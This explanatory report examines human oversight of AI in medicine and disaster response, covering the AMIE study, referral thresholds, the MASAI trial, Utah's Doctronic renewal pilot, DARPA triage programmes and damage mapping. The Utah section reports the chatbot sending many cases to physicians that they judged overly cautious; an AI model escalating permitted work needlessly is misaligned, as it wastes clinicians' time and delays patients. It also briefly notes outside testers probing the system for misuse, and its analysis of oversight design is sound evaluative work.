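*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested another version of AMIE with 100 patients at a primary care practice in Boston. Unlike actors, these patients had no script to follow. They chatted with the AI up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version told patients about possible diagnoses itself, so a physician watched every chat live through screen sharing. The physician had to stop the chat if there was an immediate risk of harm to anyone, the AI seriously distressed the patient, its advice might cause clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop.

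The physicians watching the 100 chats did not have to stop any of them. They made remarks to the patient in three cases, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. This is encouraging, but with a sample this small the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3%, and the count includes only problems that the watching physician noticed.

Ninety-eight of the patients went on to their appointments. Eight weeks later, a panel worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Physicians who didn't know which plan came from AMIE rated its diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as those of the patients' own clinicians, although the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

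The 90% figure may be too high. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgment. The clinicians received AMIE's list before the appointment, so some of the agreement may reflect its influence on them. The study also had no comparison group. It excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints, and patients needed good English and a computer. Halfway through, the researchers replaced the underlying model with a faster one, so the results combine two systems.

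Supervising AI by live observation takes a lot of physician time, because a physician must watch the whole chat in addition to the clinician who sees the patient later. That clinician did not always provide a second check. In 16 of 60 completed surveys, clinicians reported that they had no chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. Staff had to email these documents because AMIE wasn't connected to the clinic's record system. This is fixable, but a hospital that relies on clinicians to review the documents should measure how often they do so.

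### Referring the uncertain cases

Escalation saves more time because most cases never reach a clinician. Vedadi and colleagues describe a simple example from India, where a chatbot called ASHABot answers community health workers' questions on WhatsApp. If it can't answer one, it passes the question to nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer.

Most systems need a finer rule than referring only the cases the AI can't answer. In selective prediction, the AI gives each answer a confidence score and refers every case that scores below a threshold. This rule doesn't account for how well the reviewer would do. If a case is just as hard for the family doctor as for the AI, referring it takes up the doctor's time and may not improve the answer.

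Learning to defer takes the reviewer into account. It applies the break-even condition for review to each case separately and adds the cost of the reviewer's time. Let p be the chance that the AI is wrong on a particular case, and let d and f be the reviewer's catch rate and false override rate for cases of that kind. If a review costs c and an error costs L, the AI should refer the case when

pd − (1 − p)f > c/L

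Suppose reviewers catch 70% of errors but change 1% of right answers to wrong ones. Even ignoring the time reviews take, they would do more harm than good on cases where the AI has less than a 1.4% chance of being wrong. If one error is as bad as the time spent on 100 reviews, the AI should refer cases where its chance of being wrong is above 2.8%. If one error is only as bad as the time spent on 20 reviews, the threshold rises to 8.5%. A hospital should therefore set a lower threshold for blood thinners, where errors do more harm, than for hay fever tablets.

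CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, was an early medical system of this kind. It compares the AI's scores and clinicians' opinions with the right answers in past cases to learn at which scores the AI is more reliable and at which the clinician is. On past mammograms from a British screening programme, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual two readers without missing more cancers. The test used stored images, so it couldn't show how radiologists would behave if they saw only the cases the AI passed to them.

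### Setting the threshold

A hospital can set a threshold without knowing p exactly. It takes past cases with known answers, ranks them by the AI's confidence and counts how many of the AI's errors would go to a clinician at each threshold. It then chooses a threshold that refers no more cases than its reviewers have time for, and tests it on new cases, because a threshold usually performs better on the cases used to choose it than on others.

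In the service with 10,000 cases and 200 errors, suppose the 1,000 cases with the lowest confidence scores contain 120 of the errors. Reviewers fix 70% of those, or 84, which leaves 116 errors before counting correct answers that reviewers change to wrong ones. The table adds these wrong overrides, assuming they affect 1% of the correct answers reviewers see, and shows other thresholds. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical of a confidence score that works fairly well.

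| Cases referred | Errors among them | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors left | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 120 | 84 | 9 | 125 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 150 | 105 | 19 | 114 | 100 |
| 4,000 | 180 | 126 | 38 | 112 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 140 | 98 | 158 | 500 |

Having clinicians review every case leaves more errors than having them review only the 1,000 cases the AI is least confident about, and it takes ten times as long. Doubling referrals from 2,000 to 4,000 removes only one or two more errors. The AI got most of the extra cases right, and clinicians change some of those correct answers to wrong ones.

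All of this depends on the confidence score being related to accuracy. If it weren't, the 1,000 referred cases would contain only about 20 errors. Reviewers would fix 14 and introduce 10 new ones, so 50 hours of work would reduce the total from 200 to 196. A hospital should therefore ask a vendor what share of the AI's errors fall among the cases with the lowest confidence scores, since this can't be determined from the AI's accuracy alone.

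### Errors made with high confidence

With 1,000 referrals, 80 errors never reach a reviewer. The AI made these errors with fairly high confidence, and better reviewers wouldn't help because they never see the cases. Lowering the threshold for referral sends some of these errors to review, but those made with the most confidence come last. In the table, 20 errors go unreviewed unless clinicians review every case.

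A confidence score measures how strongly the AI favours an answer, given its training and the information it has about the case, so the score may be high for a false belief learned in training. Missing information may not lower the score either. For example, if a patient doesn't mention that their kidney function has worsened and the record contains no recent test, a request to renew their usual tablets looks routine.

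Brodeur and colleagues extracted the probabilities that AMIE gave to its possible diagnoses after each turn of its conversations with real patients. AMIE's uncertainty fell by a similar amount over the chat whether or not its final list was correct. A rule that referred only patients about whom AMIE stayed uncertain would therefore probably have missed many of its mistakes. Referring cases where several models disagree would help somewhat, but Kohli's nine models sometimes all gave the same wrong answer.

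A hospital can use referral rules that don't depend on the AI's confidence, such as referring every patient over 80, every prescription for a dangerous drug, or every case where the record contradicts what the patient says. These rules send many correct answers to a clinician, but they can catch errors even when the AI's confidence is high.

### Choosing between one reader and two

In breast screening, at least one radiologist can read every mammogram, with an AI score determining whether a second one does. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a randomised trial of this approach in Sweden's national screening programme. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer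 risk, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that were diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. This is a good measure for testing a referral rule because it includes cancers that the AI confidently scored as low risk and the radiologist also missed, which an agreement rate would count as successes.

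HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 women compared with 93, in a trial of 105,934 women. The trial was designed to show that the AI-supported method was no worse than two readers, and it did. AusDoc's headline claim that AI cuts interval cancers by 12% goes further than the evidence, because a difference of about 11 women could easily be due to chance. The AI group also had 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types, but this difference could just as easily be due to chance because it involves even fewer cases.

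Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detected, was significantly higher in the AI group than in the control group, where it was 73.8%. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates. The ASCO Post reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. This rule could save at most 50%, if every mammogram had one reader, so the AI must have sent only a small share to a second reader.

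MASAI is much stronger evidence than a simulation, but it doesn't show that an AI can safely clear mammograms alone, because a radiologist read every one. The AI also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial can't separate the effect of the referral rule from that of the highlighting. And the score measured the risk of cancer, which is different from the chance that the AI is wrong. A hospital that wanted to use the same approach for chatbot advice would first need a score that predicts harm as accurately as this one predicts cancer.

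### Auditing the cases nobody reviewed

A random audit is the main way to find out what a referral rule misses. In the service with 1,000 referrals a day, the other 9,000 cases contain 80 errors. If specialists audit 100 of those 9,000 cases each day, they will find an average of about 0.9 errors a day (100 × 80/9,000), and none on about two days in five.

The audit therefore corrects very few errors directly and is useful mainly for estimating how many escape. A single day's audit could not distinguish 80 escaped errors from 160. After 30 days, the specialists will have read 3,000 cases and found about 27 errors, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 53 to 118 escaped errors a day, precise enough to show that the problem is real.

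The estimate also assumes that the auditors recognise every error. If they recognise only 70%, they will find about 19 in a month and estimate that 56 errors escape a day when 80 do. The hospital can measure the auditors' catch rate by planting some errors in the audit.

The hospital can improve the audit by checking a larger share of the cases where mistakes do the most damage. Suppose 900 of the 9,000 cases involve dangerous drugs. Auditing 50 of those and 50 of the other 8,100 examines the dangerous cases at nine times the rate of the rest. To estimate the total number of errors, the hospital counts each error found among the dangerous-drug cases as 18 errors and each error found elsewhere as 162. The hospital still has to choose cases at random within each group. If the AI or its vendor picks them, the audit may miss the confident errors it is supposed to find.

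### Utah's plan for gradual autonomy

Utah's prescription pilot uses all three rules, and the balance between them is meant to shift over time. Doctronic's chatbot may only renew existing prescriptions, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). The pilot also excludes ADHD drugs and injectables (Becker's Hospital Review, *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*).

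The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the chatbot to pass a case to a physician if it finds conflicting information, if the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug, if the case is more complex than a set limit, or if a national prescription database shows a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The database check and these requests are useful because they don't depend on the AI's confidence.

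The agreement then reduces human review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after it takes effect |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Two hundred and fifty patients spread over 192 drugs is an average of 1.3 patients per drug, so physicians may never review a renewal of some drugs before the chatbot can renew them alone. Press accounts describe a different plan. Becker's Hospital Review reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, which would be about 2,250 for the nine classes in the agreement. Fierce Healthcare reported that only 10% of cases would be checked in the second phase. Anyone relying on the pilot's results should find out which rule the doctors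 followed.

Treating all the drugs alike is also hard to justify. The list includes loratadine, a common hay fever tablet, and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause severe bleeding. An error with the blood thinners could be far more serious, so it would be safer to keep requiring a physician's approval for them until many more patients have renewed them without harm.

The precision of the monthly audit in phase three depends mainly on the number of cases sampled and hardly at all on the percentage. If the chatbot renewed 400 prescriptions in a month, a 5% sample would contain 20 cases, and finding no errors among them would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 14%.

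The results so far come from phase one. In the first five months the chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and TechTarget reports that it escalated the other 28% to a physician. When the reviewing physician disagreed with a renewal and asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one physician accepted the renewal in 97% of cases, up from 91% for the first reviewer alone. The second review could only raise the figure, because nobody re-examined the renewals the first physician had approved.

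Physicians judged 31% of the clinical escalations overly cautious. If that rate applies to all the escalated cases, the chatbot referred about 9% of all requests unnecessarily. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, calls this overcaution good. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Moving the threshold this way would save physicians some work but could also let through errors that they now see, so the company should first test the new setting on past cases with known answers.

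After about three months of use, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated its chatbot's disagreements with physicians as no more than a "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, which the state thinks are unlikely to harm ordinary users. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Because a physician had to authorise every request, the lack of incidents is reassuring about the chatbot and its physicians together, but it is little evidence of how the chatbot would perform alone.

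In April 2026 Utah refused to suspend the Doctronic pilot on the grounds that a licensed physician reviewed every refill decision. Once phase two begins, physicians will review decisions only after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy, and in phase three most renewals will have no physician review. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the licensing board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October the state's programme also included pilots with the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI.

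## Trust and checking in disaster response

Physicians in Utah can review a prescription renewal the day after it goes to the pharmacy and often still correct a mistake. Reviewers have far less time after an explosion or a building collapse. DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs a contest for casualty-finding robots. Its *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) count severe bleeding as urgent if it needs treatment within five minutes, and an airway problem if it needs treatment within ten. A reviewer who takes three minutes per case would finish only one case within the five-minute limit for severe bleeding.

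Communications also fail. *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning...* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of AI to map damage after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. Each time, the images took about a day after collection to reach the computer that was to analyse them.

Disasters are rare and differ from one another, unlike the conditions a clinic sees every week. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026), a report on Microsoft's damage-mapping software, cites a study of 13 disasters in which models trained on past events lost accuracy on a new one. Responders may also find out late, or never, whether a decision was right. If someone dies under rubble, it may never be known whether they would have lived had the rescue team gone there first.

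Most of the checking therefore has to happen before the disaster, and the method depends on the use.

| Use | Check before the next disaster | What the check leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting floods and storms | Replay past events | Events more extreme than any on record |
| Ranking emergency calls | Rank past calls and compare with later outcomes | People who never got through |
| Sorting casualties | Exercises with actors and manikins | Whether real injuries look like staged ones |
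| Mapping damage | Compare maps of past disasters with ground surveys | Whether the next disaster resembles the last |

### Replaying past floods

Forecasts are the easiest of these to check because river gauges and weather stations have recorded what happened. The tester leaves the test floods out of the AI's training, gives it only the data that forecasters had on the day, and compares its forecast with the river's recorded level. The tester also has to run the existing forecasting method on the same floods, since a flood service needs to know whether the AI would improve on it.

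Records contain few of the floods that matter most. Forty years of records from one river have only a 33% chance of including at least one flood of a size that occurs once a century on average. Ten years of records from 500 rivers would contain about 50 such floods, though fewer independent ones, because one storm can flood many rivers at once.

Testers should score extreme floods separately, since an average can hide a failure on them. Suppose an AI cuts the typical error in the predicted water level from 10 cm to 8 cm on ordinary days, but raises it from 50 cm to 150 cm on the 1% of days with extreme floods. The average error over all days falls from 10.4 cm to 9.4 cm, so the AI looks more accurate even though the error has tripled on the days when people need to evacuate.

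An AI that learns from past weather has no examples of a storm stronger than any in its training data. A tester can imitate this by training the AI without the strongest storms in the data and then having it forecast them.

### Ranking emergency calls

In a disaster, a call centre may receive far more calls than its crews can respond to, and an AI could rank them by urgency. It is hard to check the ranking against what later happened to the callers, because the ranking affects what happens to them. If the AI puts a caller with a heart attack first and a crew saves them, the caller is recorded as a survivor and looks like someone who could have waited.

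An AI that ranks emergency calls by urgency can be tested on past calls, where it had no influence on the response. The dispatchers' decisions did influence the response, so what the crew found on arrival is a fairer measure of urgency than whether the patient survived. Suppose 50 of 1,000 past calls were life-threatening and crews could reach 200 callers in the first hour. The AI can be judged by how many of those 50 calls it ranks in its top 200, compared with how many the dispatchers ranked in theirs. A random order would put about ten in the top 200.

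Records of past calls leave out people who could not get through. A neighbourhood that has lost its phone network may also have the worst damage, so crews following a ranking that does well on past calls could still go to the wrong part of the city.

### An AI matched to the medic

Triage means sorting casualties by how urgently they need care. In some triage decisions, no later outcome would show which choice was right. For example, a medic may have to choose between an injured attacker and an injured victim. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) announced In the Moment, a research programme on AI for decisions like this.

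Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, written while he managed the programme, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. He contrasts this with technical measures such as error rate. Justified trust, by comparison, depends on measured reliability. The method works roughly like this:

1. The medic works through scenarios that reveal their priorities. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes a set of triage scenarios of this kind, in which the label on each answer shows whether it reflects a high or low level of some attribute, such as risk aversion. Most medical question sets instead label one answer as correct.
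2. The developers set the AI to match. In a system from one of the programme's contractors, described in Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), a language model scores each option on the chosen attributes and a separate statistical model then picks one. A few examples of the medic's decisions are enough to adapt it.
3. The researchers calculate an alignment score, which measures how closely the AI's decisions match the medic's.
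4. The medic reads the decisions of several decision-makers, and says how much they trust each one or which they would delegate to.

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues studied 64 US military medical staff, mostly combat medics. They measured four tendencies in each participant: favouring patients who are not to blame for the situation, favouring their own unit, protecting their own safety, and leaving current patients to search for more. Participants then rated their trust in AIs that were closely matched to them, poorly matched to them, or not matched to anyone (the baseline).

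Participants trusted an AI more when its decisions were closer to their own. The correlation was 0.22 when the AI was matched on one attribute and 0.23 when matched on several. Both correlations are weak, with alignment accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. When participants had to choose between the matched AI and the baseline, they chose the matched one 85% of the time.

The medics could not refuse both AIs, so the 85% shows only which one they preferred. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people that option in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, a study of everyday dilemmas. Participants rejected every AI adviser in 12% of choices when picking one to consult, and in 38% when picking one to act on their behalf. When picking one to consult, they most often chose an adviser that reasoned from their own values but recommended the opposite decision. Medics at a disaster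 are in a very different position, but they too might want a second opinion more than confirmation of their own.

British and American researchers repeated the exercise in October 2025 at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by Dstl, Britain's defence science laboratory, describes the design but gives no results. The researchers used desktop scenarios and then virtual reality to measure medics' priorities, such as how much weight a medic gives to a patient's likely quality and length of life. Medics then read the decisions of a "lead medic" and said whether they would delegate to that person.

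The participants learned only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI. This keeps their opinions about machines out of the comparison, which helps to isolate the effect of shared priorities. But it also means the trial can't show how willing they would be to delegate to a medic they knew was an AI.

### Would a matched AI save more lives?

A medic may be willing to delegate to an AI because it decides as they would, but this does not show that its decisions save more lives. Suppose one medic tends to search for more casualties, another tends to stay with the patients they have, and each prefers an AI that does the same. If searching early would save 12 of 20 people in a collapsed building and staying would save nine, the second medic's AI would save three fewer people, but the second medic would trust it as much as the first medic trusts theirs.

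People will also follow an AI whose advice is worthless. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two experiments in which participants identified threats in simulated life-or-death situations and then received random feedback from a robot. They were more inclined to change their minds when their first answer had been wrong, which gave them some protection, but the feedback still reduced their accuracy by about 20%.

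The programme's reply, as Turek told DARPA in 2022, is that difficult decisions are those where trusted decision-makers disagree and "no right answer exists", so the usual tests, which require agreed answers, cannot work. The programme borrowed an alternative from medical imaging. Radiologists often outline the same organ slightly differently. If an algorithm's outline consistently falls within the range of theirs, researchers call it comparable to human performance.

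This reply is convincing for some of the attributes and weak for others. Survival figures can't settle whether to treat an attacker before a victim, because that is a question about who ought to come first. But the choice between searching and staying affects how many people die, and exercises and records of past disasters could show which works better, and under what conditions. Falling within the range of expert decisions is also a modest achievement if the experts share a mistake.

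Even when several decisions are defensible, others are plainly wrong, such as leaving a treatable patient to bleed while bandaging a sprain. McVay and colleagues describe the aim as AI "beyond competence", which suggests that alignment is meant to come on top of medical skill. If so, an emergency service would need separate evidence of that skill. DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024) says the agency wants AI that people are willing to trust and would "not be foolish" to trust. The alignment score is evidence only of whether people are willing to trust the AI.

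The distinction matters because DARPA, according to Kitware, aims to raise the share of decisions that people delegate to the AI from 60% in the first phase of its program to 85%. DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) described plans to devote the second phase to mass-casualty events, but that phase now concerns cybersecurity. More delegation is an improvement only if the AI's decisions are at least as good as those the people delegating would have made.

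Matching an AI to someone's priorities also makes a casualty's treatment depend on whose priorities it copies. An emergency service could instead agree on one written set of priorities in advance and have the AI apply it to everyone. That would be easier to check, because testers could compare each decision with the written priorities.

### Scoring robots against known injuries

In the DARPA Triage Challenge, a three-year contest that ended in November 2026, drones and ground robots search for actors and manikins with simulated wounds. Pamplin explains in *DARPA Triage Challenge* that the actors wear chest straps that record their heart rate and breathing, and that the organisers track their positions. Because the organisers assign the wounds and measure the vital signs, they have correct answers to compare with each robot's report.

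The final of the DARPA Triage Challenge simulated the aftermath of a tornado at an outdoor market, with 54 casualties in collapsed buildings, in cars and on the ground. RoboScout, a University of Maryland team with custom-built drones and three robot dogs, won the $1.5 million grand prize (Violante, 2026, *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*).

One of the qualifying courses tests rapid triage. For each casualty, the robots must report severe bleeding, an airway problem, a less urgent injury (in someone who can or cannot walk), or death. The organisers calculate the score from the state of the reports every five seconds:

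score = 100 × Σ(Y − 0.5Z) / (C × T)

Y is the number of casualties classified correctly so far, Z is the number classified wrongly, C is the total number of casualties, and T is the number of five-second intervals. The sum runs over all the intervals, and a negative total counts as zero. Suppose there are 20 casualties and, halfway through the run, a team reports ten correctly and four wrongly. It scores 20, but would have scored 40 if it had sent the same reports at the start.

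The formula rightly rewards speed, but it treats all mistakes alike. The penalty for calling a bleeding casualty non-urgent is the same as for the reverse, although only the first mistake is likely to kill someone. The 2025 rules had a similar weakness. According to DARPA's *Systems Competition*, teams gained four points for a correct report on whether a casualty had severe bleeding and lost two for a wrong one. If a fifth of casualties were bleeding severely, a robot that always reported "absent" would earn 70% of the available points for that item while missing every case of severe bleeding.

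### What a winning score means for medics

In the last rounds of the 2026 contest, medics entered the course and used the robots' reports to decide where to go. The score had five parts:

| What the organisers measured | Points available |
|---|---|
| Share of dying casualties whom a medic reached in time | 20 |
| Finding casualties quickly | 25 |
| Classifying them quickly | 25 |
| Setting priorities for evacuation | 15 |
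| Filling the first evacuation seats with the right people | 15 |

A team also received 15 bonus points if its robots ran without remote control for at least 60% of the time. The bonus is worth three-quarters as much as reaching every dying casualty in time, which makes sense in a contest meant to advance robotics. An emergency service considering buying such a system should ask for the first row on its own. It should also ask how many casualties the same medics reach on a similar course without robots, because a score means little without that comparison.

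The timing also favours the robots, which start ten minutes before the medics. Under the DARPA rules, nobody's condition gets worse during those ten minutes, but at a real disaster a casualty who needed treatment for bleeding within five minutes could be dead before the medics start.

Medics can correct a robot's label when they reach the casualty, but the label influences whom they reach. A false report of severe bleeding wastes a medic's time on a short trip, but if a robot labels a living person "deceased", medics may never come. The mistake may then go uncorrected, like a confident AI error that never reaches a reviewer. Testers should report how often robots label living people as dead, and a service could require another robot or a person to check that label before medics act on it.

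Staged injuries may also be easier to assess than real ones, or at least different, since a robot could learn to recognise theatrical make-up. In the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage*, Gaus, a member of RoboScout, says that people are good at recognising unusual cases but robots will miss anything that wasn't in their training data.

In a separate part of the contest, teams use early measurements from the records of thousands of real trauma patients to predict whether a patient will need a life-saving treatment within about four hours of reaching hospital. Pamplin reports the 2025 results as balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: the share of patients needing treatment whom the algorithm identifies, and the share of other patients whom it correctly clears.

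None of the nine teams exceeded 80% accuracy in predicting blood transfusion, airway treatment or bleeding control from vital signs alone, the data a medic in the field is most likely to have. With detailed hospital records, at least one team exceeded 80% for each of the three. Even 80% accuracy would produce many false alarms. If 10 of 100 patients need a transfusion and the algorithm is 80% accurate both for them and for the other 90, it will flag eight of the 10 along with 18 patients who don't need one.

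These records are closer to a real disaster than an exercise is, but the "right answer" in them is what doctors did. For example, a doctor may have given blood to someone who would have recovered without it. The patients were also treated in a working trauma system, which a mass-casualty event could overwhelm.

### Mapping damaged buildings

After an earthquake or hurricane, relief agencies need to know which neighbourhoods to go to first. Microsoft's HASTE software produces a damage map from satellite or aerial images taken after the disaster. An analyst marks some damaged and undamaged buildings, and the software trains a small model on those examples and applies it to the rest of the scene. Because the model learns from the current disaster, unfamiliar disasters are less of a problem. After the 2023 wildfire in Lahaina, Hawaii, images became available at 9 am and the map was ready by 1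 pm.

Robinson and colleagues report how well several maps did:

| Disaster and area | Checked against | Damaged buildings found | Flagged buildings that were damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Melissa, Black River | Reading of images | 96% | 82% |
| Hurricane Melissa, Montego Bay | Reading of images | 86% | 71% |
| Hurricane Melissa, St. Elizabeth | Reading of images | 76% | 91% |
| Rolling Fork tornado | Ground survey | 80% | 86% |

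The Jamaican figures for Hurricane Melissa, which struck in October 2025, measure the model's agreement with a person who looked at images taken from above. Neither the person nor the model can detect a wrecked interior beneath an intact roof. The result from Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in 2023 is stronger evidence because inspectors had visited the buildings.

Another check against ground truth gave much worse results. Robinson and colleagues cite a study by Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder of health facilities after the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey, in which Microsoft's map correctly identified 94% of undamaged facilities but only 43% of damaged ones. One cause was that the software did not count rubble outside a building's outline as damage to that building. Combining predictions over a wider area raised the share of damaged facilities identified to 71%, but also produced more false alarms.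 Such a map is therefore more useful for choosing a neighbourhood than for deciding whether a particular hospital is still standing.

Clouds hid 65,000 of the 110,000 buildings in the Black River images. HASTE marks such buildings as unknown, and anyone who shares the map should keep that label, because readers could easily mistake a blank area for an undamaged one.

### Correcting the count with a ground survey

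A survey of a small sample can correct the total. Suppose an AI flags 3,000 of a city's 10,000 buildings as destroyed. Surveyors visit a random sample of the flagged buildings and find that 80% really are destroyed. They also visit a random sample of the other 7,000 and find that 5% are destroyed. The corrected total is

(3,000 × 0.80) + (7,000 × 0.05) = 2,400 + 350 = 2,750

The AI's total of 3,000 destroyed buildings was too high by only 250, but 950 of its labels were wrong. It flagged 600 buildings that were not destroyed and missed 350 that were. These mistakes partly cancel out in the total, but a family in one of the 350 missed buildings is still affected by the error.

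Surveyors under pressure will want to visit only the flagged buildings, because they expect to find people who need help there. They would then confirm 2,400 destroyed buildings and have no way to estimate the 350 that the map missed. If they visit 200 unflagged buildings and find ten destroyed, the 95% confidence interval for the number missed runs from about 170 to 630. Even with such a wide interval, a relief agency would know that the map has missed many destroyed buildings.

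The sample must be random, which is difficult when roads are blocked. Surveyors who visit only the buildings they can reach may be sampling the less damaged parts of the city. The error rates also apply only to one map of one disaster, so an agency can't reuse the 80% and 5% for the next earthquake, and sometimes not even for the next district.

The corrected total helps an agency decide how many tents to send. But it doesn't show which 350 of the 7,000 unflagged buildings are destroyed, so search teams still need residents' reports and their own inspections.

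### When satellites and drones disagree

Without a ground survey, an agency might compare the satellite map with drone images, which are taken from lower and show more detail. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for 15,814 buildings after Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. People had labelled the damage in both sets of images on the same scale. The labels differed for 29% of the buildings, and those from satellite images showed significantly less damage.

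The drone labels are not necessarily correct, even though a drone image can be ten times sharper than a satellite image. Flood damage may not be visible from above at any resolution, and the study had no labels from inspectors on the ground. It shows that the two sources are not interchangeable, but not which one is more accurate. Because the sources differ, an AI trained on satellite labels could score very well in tests on other satellite labels and still understate the damage.

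Mistakes of this kind have already led to the loss of homes. The same article cites a US National Academies finding that after Hurricane Laura, officials used drone images instead of physical inspections, and repairable houses were demolished because people mislabelled the damage. The agencies then lost trust in remote inspections and rejected them for future disasters, though such inspections might have helped with less drastic decisions. A damage map may be good enough for choosing where to send a survey team, but demolition can wait until an inspector has seen the house.

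### Using a damage map during a hurricane

In responding to Hurricanes Debby and Helene, the State of Florida used an AI system to assess damage from drone images. Its developers believe it was the first such system used in a real disaster response. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025) reports that, in preparation, the project labelled 21,716 buildings from ten disasters and trained 91 disaster practitioners.

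The worst problems came from outside the model. Connections in the field were slow, so a team at Dekle Beach reduced the resolution of its images before sending them. The developers judged the AI's output invalid and withheld it. Once they had the full-resolution images, the AI gave 82.6% of the buildings a different label. Correcting building outlines that didn't line up with the images also changed 39.1% of the labels.

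Withholding the map was a good example of oversight. The developers knew what resolution the model needed, could see that these images were too coarse, and had the authority to stop the output. Emergency managers who received the same map on its own would have had little reason to doubt it. A simple automatic check could provide part of this oversight by rejecting images coarser than those used to test the model.

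The managers also had trouble using valid maps. The files required specialist mapping software, and the one specialist available during Debby was soon overloaded. For Helene, the developers added ordinary documents that listed buildings by street address. The lists make the AI's labels easier to read and check, because a crew can compare them with the houses on a street.

An agency can look for such failures before a hurricane by rehearsing with reduced images, misaligned outlines and no internet connection. It should record how long the map takes to reach its user and whether anyone notices when it is wrong. It also needs to decide beforehand what crews will do if no map arrives. In one case during Helene, people had to carry the images out of the disaster area by hand, and the AI could not analyse them until the drone teams had gone home.

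## Harms that an accurate, supervised system can still cause

An agency that has relied on good AI damage maps for years may have few people left who can assess damage without them, and crews will need those people if a map doesn't arrive. An AI can cause this loss of skill without making a single mistake, so the harm won't show up in its error rate.

### Loss of skill

People who hand a task to a machine get less practice at it and may pay less attention when they do it themselves. The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen.

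*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that began using an AI tool in late 2021, but only on some days. In the three months before, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 colonoscopies they did without the AI, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

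The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so a heavier workload could explain the drop. The number rose mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises other published objections: the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, nobody recorded how long the endoscopists spent looking, and the endoscopists found as many advanced adenomas as before.

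The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but another result from their study makes other explanations hard to dismiss. In the colonoscopies done with AI during the same three months, the detection rate was 25.3%, still below the earlier 28.4%. If the AI helps and the patients were similar, that rate should have been higher. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that randomised trials may overstate the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group have become worse at working without it.

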